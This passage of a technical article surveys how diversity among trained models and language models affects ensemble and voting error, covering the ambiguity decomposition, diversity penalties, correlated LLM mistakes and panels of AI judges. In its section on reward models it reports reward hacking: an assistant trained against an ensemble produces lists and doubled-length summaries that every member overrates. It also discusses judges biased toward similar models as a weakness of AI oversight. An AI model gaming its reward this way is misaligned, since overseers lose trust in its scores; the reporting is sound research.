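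Some mixtures worked much better than others. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures, and votes among three of their programs achieved 59% of the possible gain. Votes among five programs from two weak models, Ministral 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, were less reliable than the individual programs were on average. Different models tended to fail together more on boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary tests, even though boundary cases are where checking one program against another would be most useful.

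The practical gain from voting was small. A single program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a majority vote among three programs and 91% for a vote among five. The most reliable combination of two models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97%, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%. For these problems, someone who knew which model was best would have done better to use it alone than to combine it with a weaker one. This comparison applies to majority voting. A 1-out-of-2 system would still gain from any second program that succeeded where the first failed.

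Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 partly correct programs to see what had gone wrong. One problem was to decide whether values on a grid were connected. On this problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same basic mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's size, instead of the layout. The researchers call such cases an illusion of diversity. Different failure patterns are still useful in a working system, whatever their cause, but the shared mistake matters because inputs outside the test set may make all the programs that share it fail together.

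These results come from contest problems of medium difficulty, because the researchers removed problems that nearly all or hardly any programs solved. They also left out the largest frontier models. In this sample, stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, partly because they avoided simple errors common among the weaker ones. However, programs from the same strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs.

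## From programs to trained models: how diversity enters ensemble error

In the probability models, a methodology fixes how likely each possible program is, and each development draws one program at random. For trained models, the methodology corresponds to a *training recipe*, which consists of the training data, the *architecture* (the model's internal layout) and the *objective* (the quantity that training reduces). Each training run draws one model from those the recipe could produce. The difficulty θ(x) of an input x is the share of runs whose model gets x wrong. If engineers run one recipe 100 times with different random seeds and 30 of the models mislabel a certain photograph, its difficulty is about 0.3.

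The formulas then carry over. The average probability that two runs of the same recipe both err is E[θ²], and for one run each of recipes A and B it is E[θAθB]. Changing only the seed (unforced diversity) leaves the difficulty function unchanged, while changing the data, architecture or objective (forced diversity) generally gives a new one. Engineers can also measure θ far more easily for models than for software, because another run of a small model takes only some computing time.

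### Where the translation is loose

Two training runs on the same data have more in common than two teams working from the same specification, because nearly everything either model learns comes from the data. As with teams and their specification, the runs are independent draws if we treat the data as fixed, but not if the data are still to be collected, because the same unknown data will then influence both runs. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) allows either view, since the randomness in its theory can come from the training data or from a network's starting parameters.

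Some methods train several models together and reward them for differing. This deliberately breaks the assumption that the models are sampled independently, much as a manager does by telling the second team to avoid the first team's algorithm.

An ensemble that labels photographs also has no safe default output, unlike a reactor's protection system, so it has to combine its members' outputs. The results for 1-out-of-2 systems therefore give the probability that at least one model is right, which is useful only if there is a way to identify the right one.

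### The error of an average

The effect of diversity is clearest in *regression*, where models predict a number and squared error measures how wrong they are. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact formula for it. Let y be the true value, fᵢ the prediction of member i, and f̄ the average prediction. Each member's error splits into two parts:

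fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members produces three terms. The cross term is 2(f̄ − y) times the average of fᵢ − f̄, which is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. Rearranging what remains gives the *ambiguity decomposition*:

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The squared error of an ensemble's averaged prediction equals the members' mean squared error minus their spread, which is the mean squared distance of their predictions from the average. Suppose the true value is 10 and two models predict 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, with a mean of 10. Both predictions are 3 away from their average of 11, so the spread is 9. The squared error of the average is 1, which equals 10 − 9.

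Since the spread cannot be negative, averaging is never worse in expectation than picking a member at random, but it can be worse than using the best member. If the true value is 10 and two models predict 10 and 14, their average of 12 has a squared error of 4, while the first model is exactly right.

More spread helps only if the members' own errors do not rise by as much, although the formula seems to imply that more spread is always better, and Krogh and Vedelsby wrote that they wanted the networks to disagree. If the two predictions move from 8 and 14 to 6 and 16, the spread grows from 9 to 25, the mean squared error grows from 10 to 26, and the average is still wrong by 1. When Krogh and Vedelsby increased the spread by withholding different training examples from each of five networks, the ensemble did no better than when all five had the full set. They found that in other set-ups the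 error could rise or fall.

Engineers can measure the spread on unlabelled inputs, because calculating it doesn't require the true value. A large spread guarantees a large mean squared error among the members, because the left side of the formula cannot be negative. The members' error can also be large when the spread is small, since they may all be wrong in the same way.

### Repeating the training

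The ambiguity decomposition describes one ensemble that already exists. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, instead averaged over all the ensembles that training might produce. For M members and a given input, their result is

expected squared error = bias² + variance / M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance.

*Bias* is the difference between the members' average prediction over many training runs and the truth. *Variance* is how much a member's prediction changes from run to run, averaged over the members. *Covariance* is positive if the members tend to predict higher than usual in the same runs.

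Suppose a recipe's predictions on some input are 2 too high on average and have a variance of 4. A single model has an expected squared error of 2² + 4 = 8. Four independent runs have no covariance, so their average has an expected squared error of 4 + 4/4 = 5. More runs would bring the error closer to the squared bias of 4 but never below it, because every run shares the bias.

A second recipe can cancel the bias of the first. If its predictions are 2 too low on average, with the same variance, one model from each recipe gives 0 + 4/2 = 2, compared with 4 + 4/2 = 6 for two models from the first recipe. Wood and colleagues call the part of the bias that cancels in this way the *disparity* between the recipes. It is zero when all members come from one recipe or from recipes with the same bias, so using a different architecture does not guarantee an improvement.

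Ueda and Nakano's covariance differs from the one in the Littlewood–Miller model. It compares training runs on a single input and is zero when the runs are independent. It resembles the extra term that common influences add. The Littlewood–Miller covariance measures whether two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. Its nearest counterpart here is the tendency of two recipes to have biases in the same direction on the same inputs.

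Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, connected the two decompositions and found that the members' variance appears in both parts of the ambiguity formula, adding to the spread and to the members' own errors. In the example with four runs, the members' expected squared error is 8 and their expected spread is 3, so the ensemble's expected squared error is 5, as before. If the variance doubled to 8, the ensemble would be more diverse but less accurate, because the spread would rise by 3 to 6 while the members' error would rise by 4 to 12, giving an ensemble error of 6.

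### Classification and majority votes

A *classifier* chooses among categories, often by giving each a probability. Training usually reduces the *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct category, so it heavily penalises confident mistakes. Wood and colleagues show that this loss and many others split up as squared error does:

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity.

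Diversity is again a measure of spread that does not depend on the correct answer. For cross-entropy, the formula requires combining the members by taking the geometric mean of their probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With the more common arithmetic mean, the ensemble's loss is still never higher than the members' average loss, but the improvement depends on which category is correct.

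Wood and colleagues prove that when a majority vote's error is measured as the share of wrong answers, no formula can give the benefit of combining classifiers from their outputs alone. Suppose three classifiers choose between two possible answers. If two are right and one is wrong, their average error is 1/3 and the vote's error is 0. If one is right and two are wrong, their average error is 2/3 and the vote's error is 1. The amount of disagreement is the same, but it lowers the error by 1/3 in the first case and raises it by 1/3 in the second. Earlier researchers called these "good" and "bad" diversity. The example of methodologies P, Q and R, where mixing made a majority vote worse, contained only bad diversity.

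Diversity can still be worth some loss of individual accuracy. *Decision trees* classify an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, and a *random forest* is an ensemble of these trees that restricts each test to a random selection of the input's features. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Wood and colleagues compared a random forest with an ensemble whose trees differed only in their random samples of the training data. The forest did worse when it had few trees, but overtook the other ensemble as both grew, because its more varied trees gained more from voting.

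### How far two classifiers can disagree

For two classifiers with only two possible answers, a simple identity links disagreement to error. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates, d the share of inputs on which they disagree, and j the share on which both are wrong. Whenever they disagree, exactly one is wrong. Adding e₁ and e₂ therefore counts each disagreement once and each joint error twice, so e₁ + e₂ = d + 2j, and

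j = (e₁ + e₂ − d) / 2.

Two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of inputs have these possibilities, among others:

| Share of inputs on which they disagree | Share on which both are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 18% (independent errors) | 1% |
| 20% | 0% |

They cannot disagree on more than 20% of inputs, because j cannot be negative. In general, d is at most e₁ + e₂. If two classifiers disagree on 60% of inputs, their error rates add up to at least 60%, so at least one is wrong on 30% or more.

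At fixed error rates, more disagreement always means fewer joint errors. But a training method that increases disagreement may also change the error rates. Suppose two classifiers each start at 10% error and disagree on 10% of inputs. If the second one's error rises to 30% and the disagreement also rises to 30%, they are still wrong together on 5% of inputs, and all the extra disagreement comes from the second classifier's new mistakes.

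The identity also gives engineers some information about accuracy when they have no labels. The average of the two error rates is at least d/2, and the rates differ by at most d. *On Bias Plus Variance* describes bounds like the second one, which depend on the two classifiers but not on the correct answers. If one classifier is known to be wrong on 10% of inputs and another disagrees with it on 5%, the second is wrong on between 5% and 15%.

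With more than two categories, two classifiers can disagree while both are wrong. The formula for j then gives only a lower limit, but d still cannot exceed e₁ + e₂.

### Negative correlation learning

In the 1990s, researchers began to build disagreement into the training of *neural networks*, which are models made of layers of simple connected units. Brown and colleagues trace the idea to Rosen, who in 1996 trained networks one after another with a penalty for making errors correlated with those of earlier ones. Liu and Yao then trained all the networks at once, in a method they called *negative correlation learning*. In its simplest form, it reduces

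members' mean squared error − λ × spread,

where λ sets how strongly training rewards spread. The ambiguity decomposition lets us rewrite this as

squared error of the average + (1 − λ) × spread.

With λ = 0, each network trains separately. With λ = 1, only the averaged prediction matters, and the networks train as if they were one large model. In the earlier example, the predictions were 8 and 14 and the true value was 10. Separate training moves the first prediction up and the second down. With λ = 1, training moves both down by the same amount because their average, 11, is too high, so the first prediction moves further from the true value.

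If λ is above 1, pushing the predictions further apart lowers the objective without limit. Brown and colleagues derived a slightly looser upper bound of M/(M − 1) for M networks, above which the objective has no minimum. In their experiments, the networks' parameters grew uncontrollably when λ was near that bound.

Below the limit, the penalty sometimes worked well. On a data set about a chemical property of molecules, twelve small networks had a mean squared error of 0.59 with the penalty and 0.77 without it. On Boston house prices, however, bagging and boosting, two standard ways of building ensembles, clearly beat it. Brown and colleagues also found that the gain shrank as the individual networks became larger. Reeve and Brown (2018) later found, in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, that rewarding diversity acts as the inverse of regularisation, which restrains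 a model so that it does not fit its training data too closely. This may explain the shrinking gain, since small networks may benefit from more freedom to fit the data, while large ones already have plenty.

### What diversity penalties cost large networks

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this kind of penalty on modern image classifiers. They trained 574 ensembles on four data sets, with four networks in each ensemble, or three for the largest data set, ImageNet. They used four measures of disagreement, and trained with a reward or a penalty for it at various strengths. They then compared the accuracy of each ensemble with that of a standard one, whose networks had the same recipe and differed only through random choices in training:

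| Networks | Training | Worse than standard | No clear change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Rewards disagreement | 14% | 8% | 78% |
| Large | Rewards disagreement | 61% | 29% | 10% |
| Small | Penalises disagreement | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Large | Penalises disagreement | 26% | 50% | 24% |

The paper's main text gives the share of small networks that improved as 73%, not 78%. The exact percentages depend on which strengths the researchers tried, so they matter less than the reversal between small and large networks. For large networks, rewarding disagreement did more harm than good under all four measures. The benefit for small networks was less uniform, and under one measure rewarding disagreement hurt them about as often as it helped.

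On ImageNet, a standard ensemble of large ResNet 18 networks classified 71.5% of test images correctly. A moderate reward for disagreement lowered this to 71.1%, and a strong one to 70.2%. These figures have no error margins, because repeating the training would have taken too much computation, but they follow the same pattern as the results on the smaller data sets.

Abe and colleagues trace the harm to inputs that large networks already classify correctly and with confidence. If two networks both give the correct category a probability of 0.99, they can disagree only if at least one changes its prediction. If one drops to 0.60, their average falls to about 0.80. The reward would do less damage if it changed only wrong answers, but nobody can know during training which test inputs the networks will get wrong. The researchers found that a standard ensemble would have correctly classified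 most of the test images on which the reward produced the most disagreement. The same was true for small networks, but they make more mistakes and so have more to gain.

Two further experiments support this explanation. The first used squared error instead of cross-entropy. Predictions can then be too high as well as too low, so their errors can cancel. With this change, rewarding disagreement improved 12 of 16 ensembles of large networks. In the second, training the networks to be less confident reduced the harm but did not remove it.

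The researchers also formed more than 1,000 ensembles from separately trained networks. Mixing architectures helped slightly when the individual networks were equally good. Choosing better networks helped much more, even though the best ones gave nearly identical predictions. Abe and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Theisen and colleagues that also found that combining models helps less once each is large enough to fit its training data perfectly.

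### Disagreement that cancels out

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found another way rewarding disagreement can fail. They trained whole ensembles to reduce the loss of the combined prediction, which corresponds to λ = 1. On ImageNet, training the models separately gave accuracy 4 to 14 percentage points higher for all eight architectures they tried, even though the joint objective ought to be ideal, since engineers will judge the ensemble by its combined prediction.

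The earlier example shows why. With λ = 1, predictions of 6 and 16 score exactly as well as 8 and 14, because their average is the same. The networks can therefore drift apart in opposite directions without learning anything different about the task. Jeffares and colleagues call this *learner collusion*. To look for it on four regression data sets, they subtracted any constant amount by which each network's predictions differed from the ensemble's. This left the combined predictions unchanged but removed about half the apparent diversity at λ = 1. Leaving out a few networks at random also made the λ = 1 ensembles much worse, because the remaining networks no longer cancelled each other's errors. The loss was much smaller for ensembles with lower values of λ.

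A high measured spread is weak evidence that models have learned different things, because it may come from new mistakes on easy inputs or from offsets that cancel in the average.

Both papers mainly applied their rewards to labelled training data and tested on similar inputs. Abe and colleagues found the same pattern on a second test set whose images differed somewhat from the training images, but that experiment did not involve a spurious feature. In their survey of other methods, those that used only the training data to make networks differ raised accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, if at all. The larger gains came from methods that used extra data, including DivDis and D-BAT, which reward disagreement on unlabelled inputs for which the training labels may not determine the answer.

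## Whether models trained in different ways make different mistakes

Engineers can also force diversity without rewarding disagreement, by training each model with a different method. To test whether this works, researchers have to compare the models' mistakes, not just their answers, because two accurate models agree on most inputs whether or not they make the same mistakes.

### Changing one part of the recipe at a time

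Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image classifiers on ImageNet photographs. To control for accuracy, they based their main results on models that were 74–78% accurate. They paired each one with the same ResNet-50 network and counted the images that exactly one of the two classified correctly. They also combined the two models' predictions and measured the accuracy of the pair. One example of each kind of change shows the pattern:

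| What differed from the base model | Second model | Exactly one model right | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Another ResNet-50 | 8.5% | 77.3% |
| Training settings | ResNet-50 with extra regularisation | 9.7% | 77.1% |
| Architecture | EfficientNet-B0 | 11.4% | 78.7% |
| Objective | SimCLR | 12.8% | 78.4% |
| Data and objective | ALIGN | 23.0% | 83.4% |

ALIGN learned to match images with captions in a separate collection, and classified the ImageNet photographs without training on their labels. Adding ALIGN to the ResNet-50 raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points, while adding a second ResNet-50 raised it by about 1 point.

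Even so, the mistakes of ResNet-50 and ALIGN were far from independent. The published figures imply that both models were wrong on about an eighth of the images, compared with nearly a fifth for two ResNet-50s. Independent errors would have given about 6% for either pair. Changing the data and the objective together therefore removed only about half of the shared errors above that level.

The comparison can't fully separate the effects of the data and the objective, because the models that differed most from the base model were trained with a different version of both. Changing only one made much less difference. SimCLR, which was trained on the same ImageNet photographs with a different objective, differed from the base model less than one of the alternative architectures did. A model first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, with the usual objective, differed from the base model by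 only 12.5%.

The models that differed most also had different strengths. CLIP, another model trained on images and captions, did better on man-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on animals and other natural subjects. This is the pattern the Littlewood–Miller model requires, and it meant that adding weak models to a strong one could improve accuracy. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started with a model that was 82.9% accurate, added only models that were less than 77.5% accurate, and built an ensemble that was 86.7% accurate.

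### Reward models that share their pretraining

Developers usually train language models in two stages. *Pretraining* uses a very large body of general text, and *fine-tuning* then uses a smaller, specialised data set to adapt the model to a task. Two models can share the same pretraining and differ only in their fine-tuning.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much this matters for *reward models*, which learn from human preferences to score another model's answers. Developers select high-scoring answers or train the other model to produce them. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the other model may learn to exploit the error, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

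The researchers pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of text. They fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models of each size for each task. All 25 had the same architecture and fine-tuning data, and they were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidate answers was best.

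For one task, summarising Reddit posts, ensembles of five reward models chose among candidate summaries. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summaries with the original model's output:

| Reward model used to choose | Chosen summary preferred |
|---|---|
| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |
| Five models with the same pretraining seed | 87.3% |
| One model, on average | 85.3% |

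The larger reward model had been trained on the same preference data and might share some of the errors. But PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data, also preferred the ensembles' choices. The kind of ensemble made little difference on another task, which rewarded summaries for factual consistency with the source.

Separate pretraining did not prevent reward hacking. After an assistant was trained to score well with an ensemble, about half of its answers were lists, although lists made up only about 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Its summaries doubled in length. The ensemble could not correct these changes because all its members rewarded them.

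Training against a reward model changes the demand profile, to use the software term. The trained model moves towards answers that score highly, including those that every reward model in the ensemble overrates. An ensemble can therefore look safer than it will be in use if the overlap of its members' errors is measured on ordinary answers.

Later researchers tried to reduce the computation such ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes one approach, in which several small output layers share a single pretrained network. But this approach keeps the shared pretraining that limited diversity in the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues.

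### When two language models are both wrong

Models from different companies usually differ in data, architecture and training method, so they may make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public comparison of language models. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong.

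When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second collection, with 349 models and harder questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and, where they knew it, architecture. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

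This measure excludes agreement on correct answers, but it does not give the probability that both models fail. Two models could almost never fail together and still give the same wrong answer whenever they did. The probability that both fail matters most for a 1-out-of-2 system, while identical wrong answers matter more for voting and for any check based on differences between outputs.

The random baseline is also too low if some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose each model that gets a certain question wrong picks one wrong option 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. Two such models would agree with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, even if they chose independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong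 options are, and counts only the agreement beyond what those estimates predict.

A tempting wrong answer is still a problem for anyone who combines models, because many of the models may choose it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

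### Adjusting agreement for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined the two kinds of overlap in a single measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For each question, observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to the probabilities it assigns. The measure uses the average over all questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. With m options per question, and average probabilities a₁ and a₂ on the right answer, it is

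a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1).

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means that they agree completely. Suppose that two models answer 100 questions with four options each, always with full confidence, and that each gets 80 right. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.653. Two pairs with the same pattern of right and wrong answers can then have different scores:

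| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 70 |
| Exactly one right | 20 | 20 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 8 | 0 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| CAPA | 0.37 | 0.13 |

An older measure, *error consistency*, considers only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it gives both pairs the same score.

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models had higher scores, meaning their mistakes were more alike. However, *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that the same CAPA score can correspond to very different error correlations depending on the models' accuracy, which makes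 it harder to compare strong models with weak ones.

### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

CAPA calculates chance agreement as if every question were equally hard, so uneven difficulty alone can raise the score. Jo, Garg and Raghavan therefore reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues had used in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026). They estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty, and looked for agreement beyond what these estimates predicted. On the Helm data, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than predicted.

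But the adjustment can also remove real similarity. If all the models in a sample share a weakness, the questions it affects will just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared unrelated, but similarities among them emerged as the researchers added models from other companies. The researchers also prove that a sufficiently flexible description of the questions can account for any pattern of joint errors.

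The researchers could not tell whether the Helm models were independent or so similar that the method could not detect the similarity. The models in the second collection fell into two clusters, which seemed to match developers and model families but did not match overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. The researchers concluded that some of the similarity in this collection was real.

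Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found little cross-question structure in the errors of 24 models. Beyond overall skill, the main pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. Correcting for this preference left only a marginal excess of structure, which Ali linked to that same model and two pairs of near-duplicate models.

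Adjusting for difficulty helps researchers judge whether two models are unusually alike, but the benefit of adding a second model depends on how often both are wrong, whatever the reason. If one scale of difficulty explains all the agreement between companies' models, then the companies' recipes produce models that tend to get the same questions wrong. A pair from two companies would then have little advantage over two equally good models from one recipe.

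Errors in the answer key make right answers look like shared mistakes. Suppose that the key is wrong on 4% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and that two models make real mistakes on 5% of the questions, independently of each other. Each model will appear to be wrong 8.6% of the time, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.4. The effect grows as models improve, because errors in the key then account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. This could partly explain why more accurate models seem to make more similar mistakes.

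An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) suggests that faulty answer keys are not always the main cause. It flagged 5.5% of the key's answers to a set of estimation questions as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. The models were small, though, so their real mistakes would tend to outnumber those in the key.

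Forecasting poses a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so their errors would correlate even if their forecasts didn't. If half the events happen, two unrelated sets of forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2 would have errors with a correlation of about 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models forecast in similar ways.

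### Panels of AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models as *judges* of other models' answers, and often combine several in a panel. Researchers summarise the overlap between judges as an *effective number* of independent votes. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single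 model was right 71.8% of the time.

Kohli allowed for difficulty by grouping the questions according to how much 100 human annotators disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5% with finer groups. But the questions that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models, so difficulty for models could explain more of it.

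Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on 400 pairs of answers, of which the judges had to choose the better one:

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
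| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

*Open-weight* models have parameters that anyone can download, and the six *frontier* models, in the second and third rows, are more capable. The three frontier models from different companies made the most similar mistakes, but their panel was also the most accurate. This is possible because the effective number of votes doesn't measure how accurate each vote is. On a second data set, where the frontier models were only slightly better than the others, the mixed panel's majority vote was the most accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three companies' models.

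The correlation between frontier models' mistakes barely changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. However, they measured difficulty by the open-weight models' mistakes, which had little in common with the frontier models' mistakes. They also changed up to 10% of the reference answers at random, which had little effect on the correlation, but they did this for the weaker judges. The calculation with a faulty answer key suggests that wrong reference answers would affect the correlation more for accurate judges.

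Choosing judges from different model families does not reliably help. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check product descriptions and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but it still beat each judge alone. Hossain and colleagues also found more similar errors within families on one data set, but found the reverse on another.

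### Where shared mistakes come from

Shared data, starting weights and training methods can all be common influences on models. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish errors caused by random choices in training from errors caused by the data. Retraining with a new seed can remove only the first kind.

If a group makes up 1 in 1,000 of the population, a random training set of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from it, in which case every model trained on that set will lack evidence about the group. With 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more data will help. In an earlier experiment, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues found that systems with shared training data tended to fail the same individuals (*Picking on the Same Person*, 2022). The results were less clear for systems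 built on the same pretrained model.

The effect of shared starting weights seems to depend on what those weights already contain. Before pretraining, they are random numbers. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), which studies ways to get past models' safeguards, models that shared only these numbers were no more alike than models that did not. After pretraining, the weights hold most of what the model has learned. The reward models in *Helping or Herding?* agreed more when they started from the same pretrained weights than when they started from separate runs of the same pretraining recipe.

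Different companies' models may also have learned from much of the same text, or from each other's output. When one model generates training data for another, its mistakes can pass to the second model. If the first model or a closely related one then judges the second, its scores may be biased in the second model's favour, which *Who Judges Matters* (2026) calls "preference leakage". Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer partly to avoid such effects, but that does not rule out copying between companies.

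The evidence does not show which of these influences matters most for commercial models. Hossain and colleagues tested one possible cause by fine-tuning three open-weight models with the same preference-training method. The average correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.17 to 0.15, so this kind of training alone probably does not explain the similarity of frontier models.

A larger change of method may do more to reduce shared errors. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compares models that sort political texts into categories. On one task, pairs of text-generating models shared 63% of the errors that either made. RoBERTa, an older type of model designed to analyse text instead of generating it, shared about a quarter of its errors with them. These figures do not adjust for accuracy, so part of the difference may come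 from different error rates.

### When one model checks or trains another

A judge that would make the same mistake as the model it checks is likely to mark the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the key, and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own were wrong.

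Goel and colleagues found the same bias when nine judges graded written answers from 39 models without an answer key. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Using a judge from a different company than the model therefore doesn't avoid the bias if the two make similar mistakes.

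Shared mistakes can also spread when one model uses another's answer as advice. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses a model that is more likely to accept an outside answer if it already gave that answer a high probability. If two advisers have the same error rate, the one whose mistakes match the model's own tendencies will mislead it more often.

Differences between models are also useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The stronger models began with an average accuracy of 75.1% and gained 7.4 points, finishing 3.3 points ahead of the weaker models. They gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes were less alike, and this relationship weakened but remained after the researchers allowed for the gap in accuracy. These are correlations, and the researchers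 note that proving causation would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

A second model can still help find errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compares disagreement from another model with the first model's own uncertainty as signs that an answer may be wrong. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, disagreement was the better sign whether or not the second model was much more capable. Agreement is less informative. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

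## DivDis: training heads to disagree, then choosing among them

Models trained by different methods can still make the same mistakes, partly because a wrong rule may fit the training data as well as the right one. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) proposed DivDis for this situation. It trains one network to produce several different rules that all fit the training data, then uses a little extra information to choose one.

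### Data that several rules fit

In the earlier example of cows on grass and camels on sand, a classifier can label every training photograph correctly by using either the animal or the ground. Data like these are *underspecified*, meaning several rules fit them equally well. Neither adding more photographs of the same kind nor testing on photographs held back from the same collection would show which rule is right, because both rules label those correctly too. The rules give different answers only for cows on sand and camels on grass, which the training data lack.

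*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls a rule like "grass means cow" a *shortcut*. Real systems seem to use such rules. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona describe a recognition system that labeled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For two photographs of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

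D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a whole training procedure "underspecified" if it could return many models that do equally well on held-back data. They retrained models for images, language and medical records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. The models scored about the same on ordinary tests but differently on tests of how they would behave in use. A model trained with a new seed can therefore learn a different rule, but nobody controls which one.

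### Why networks prefer the simplest rule

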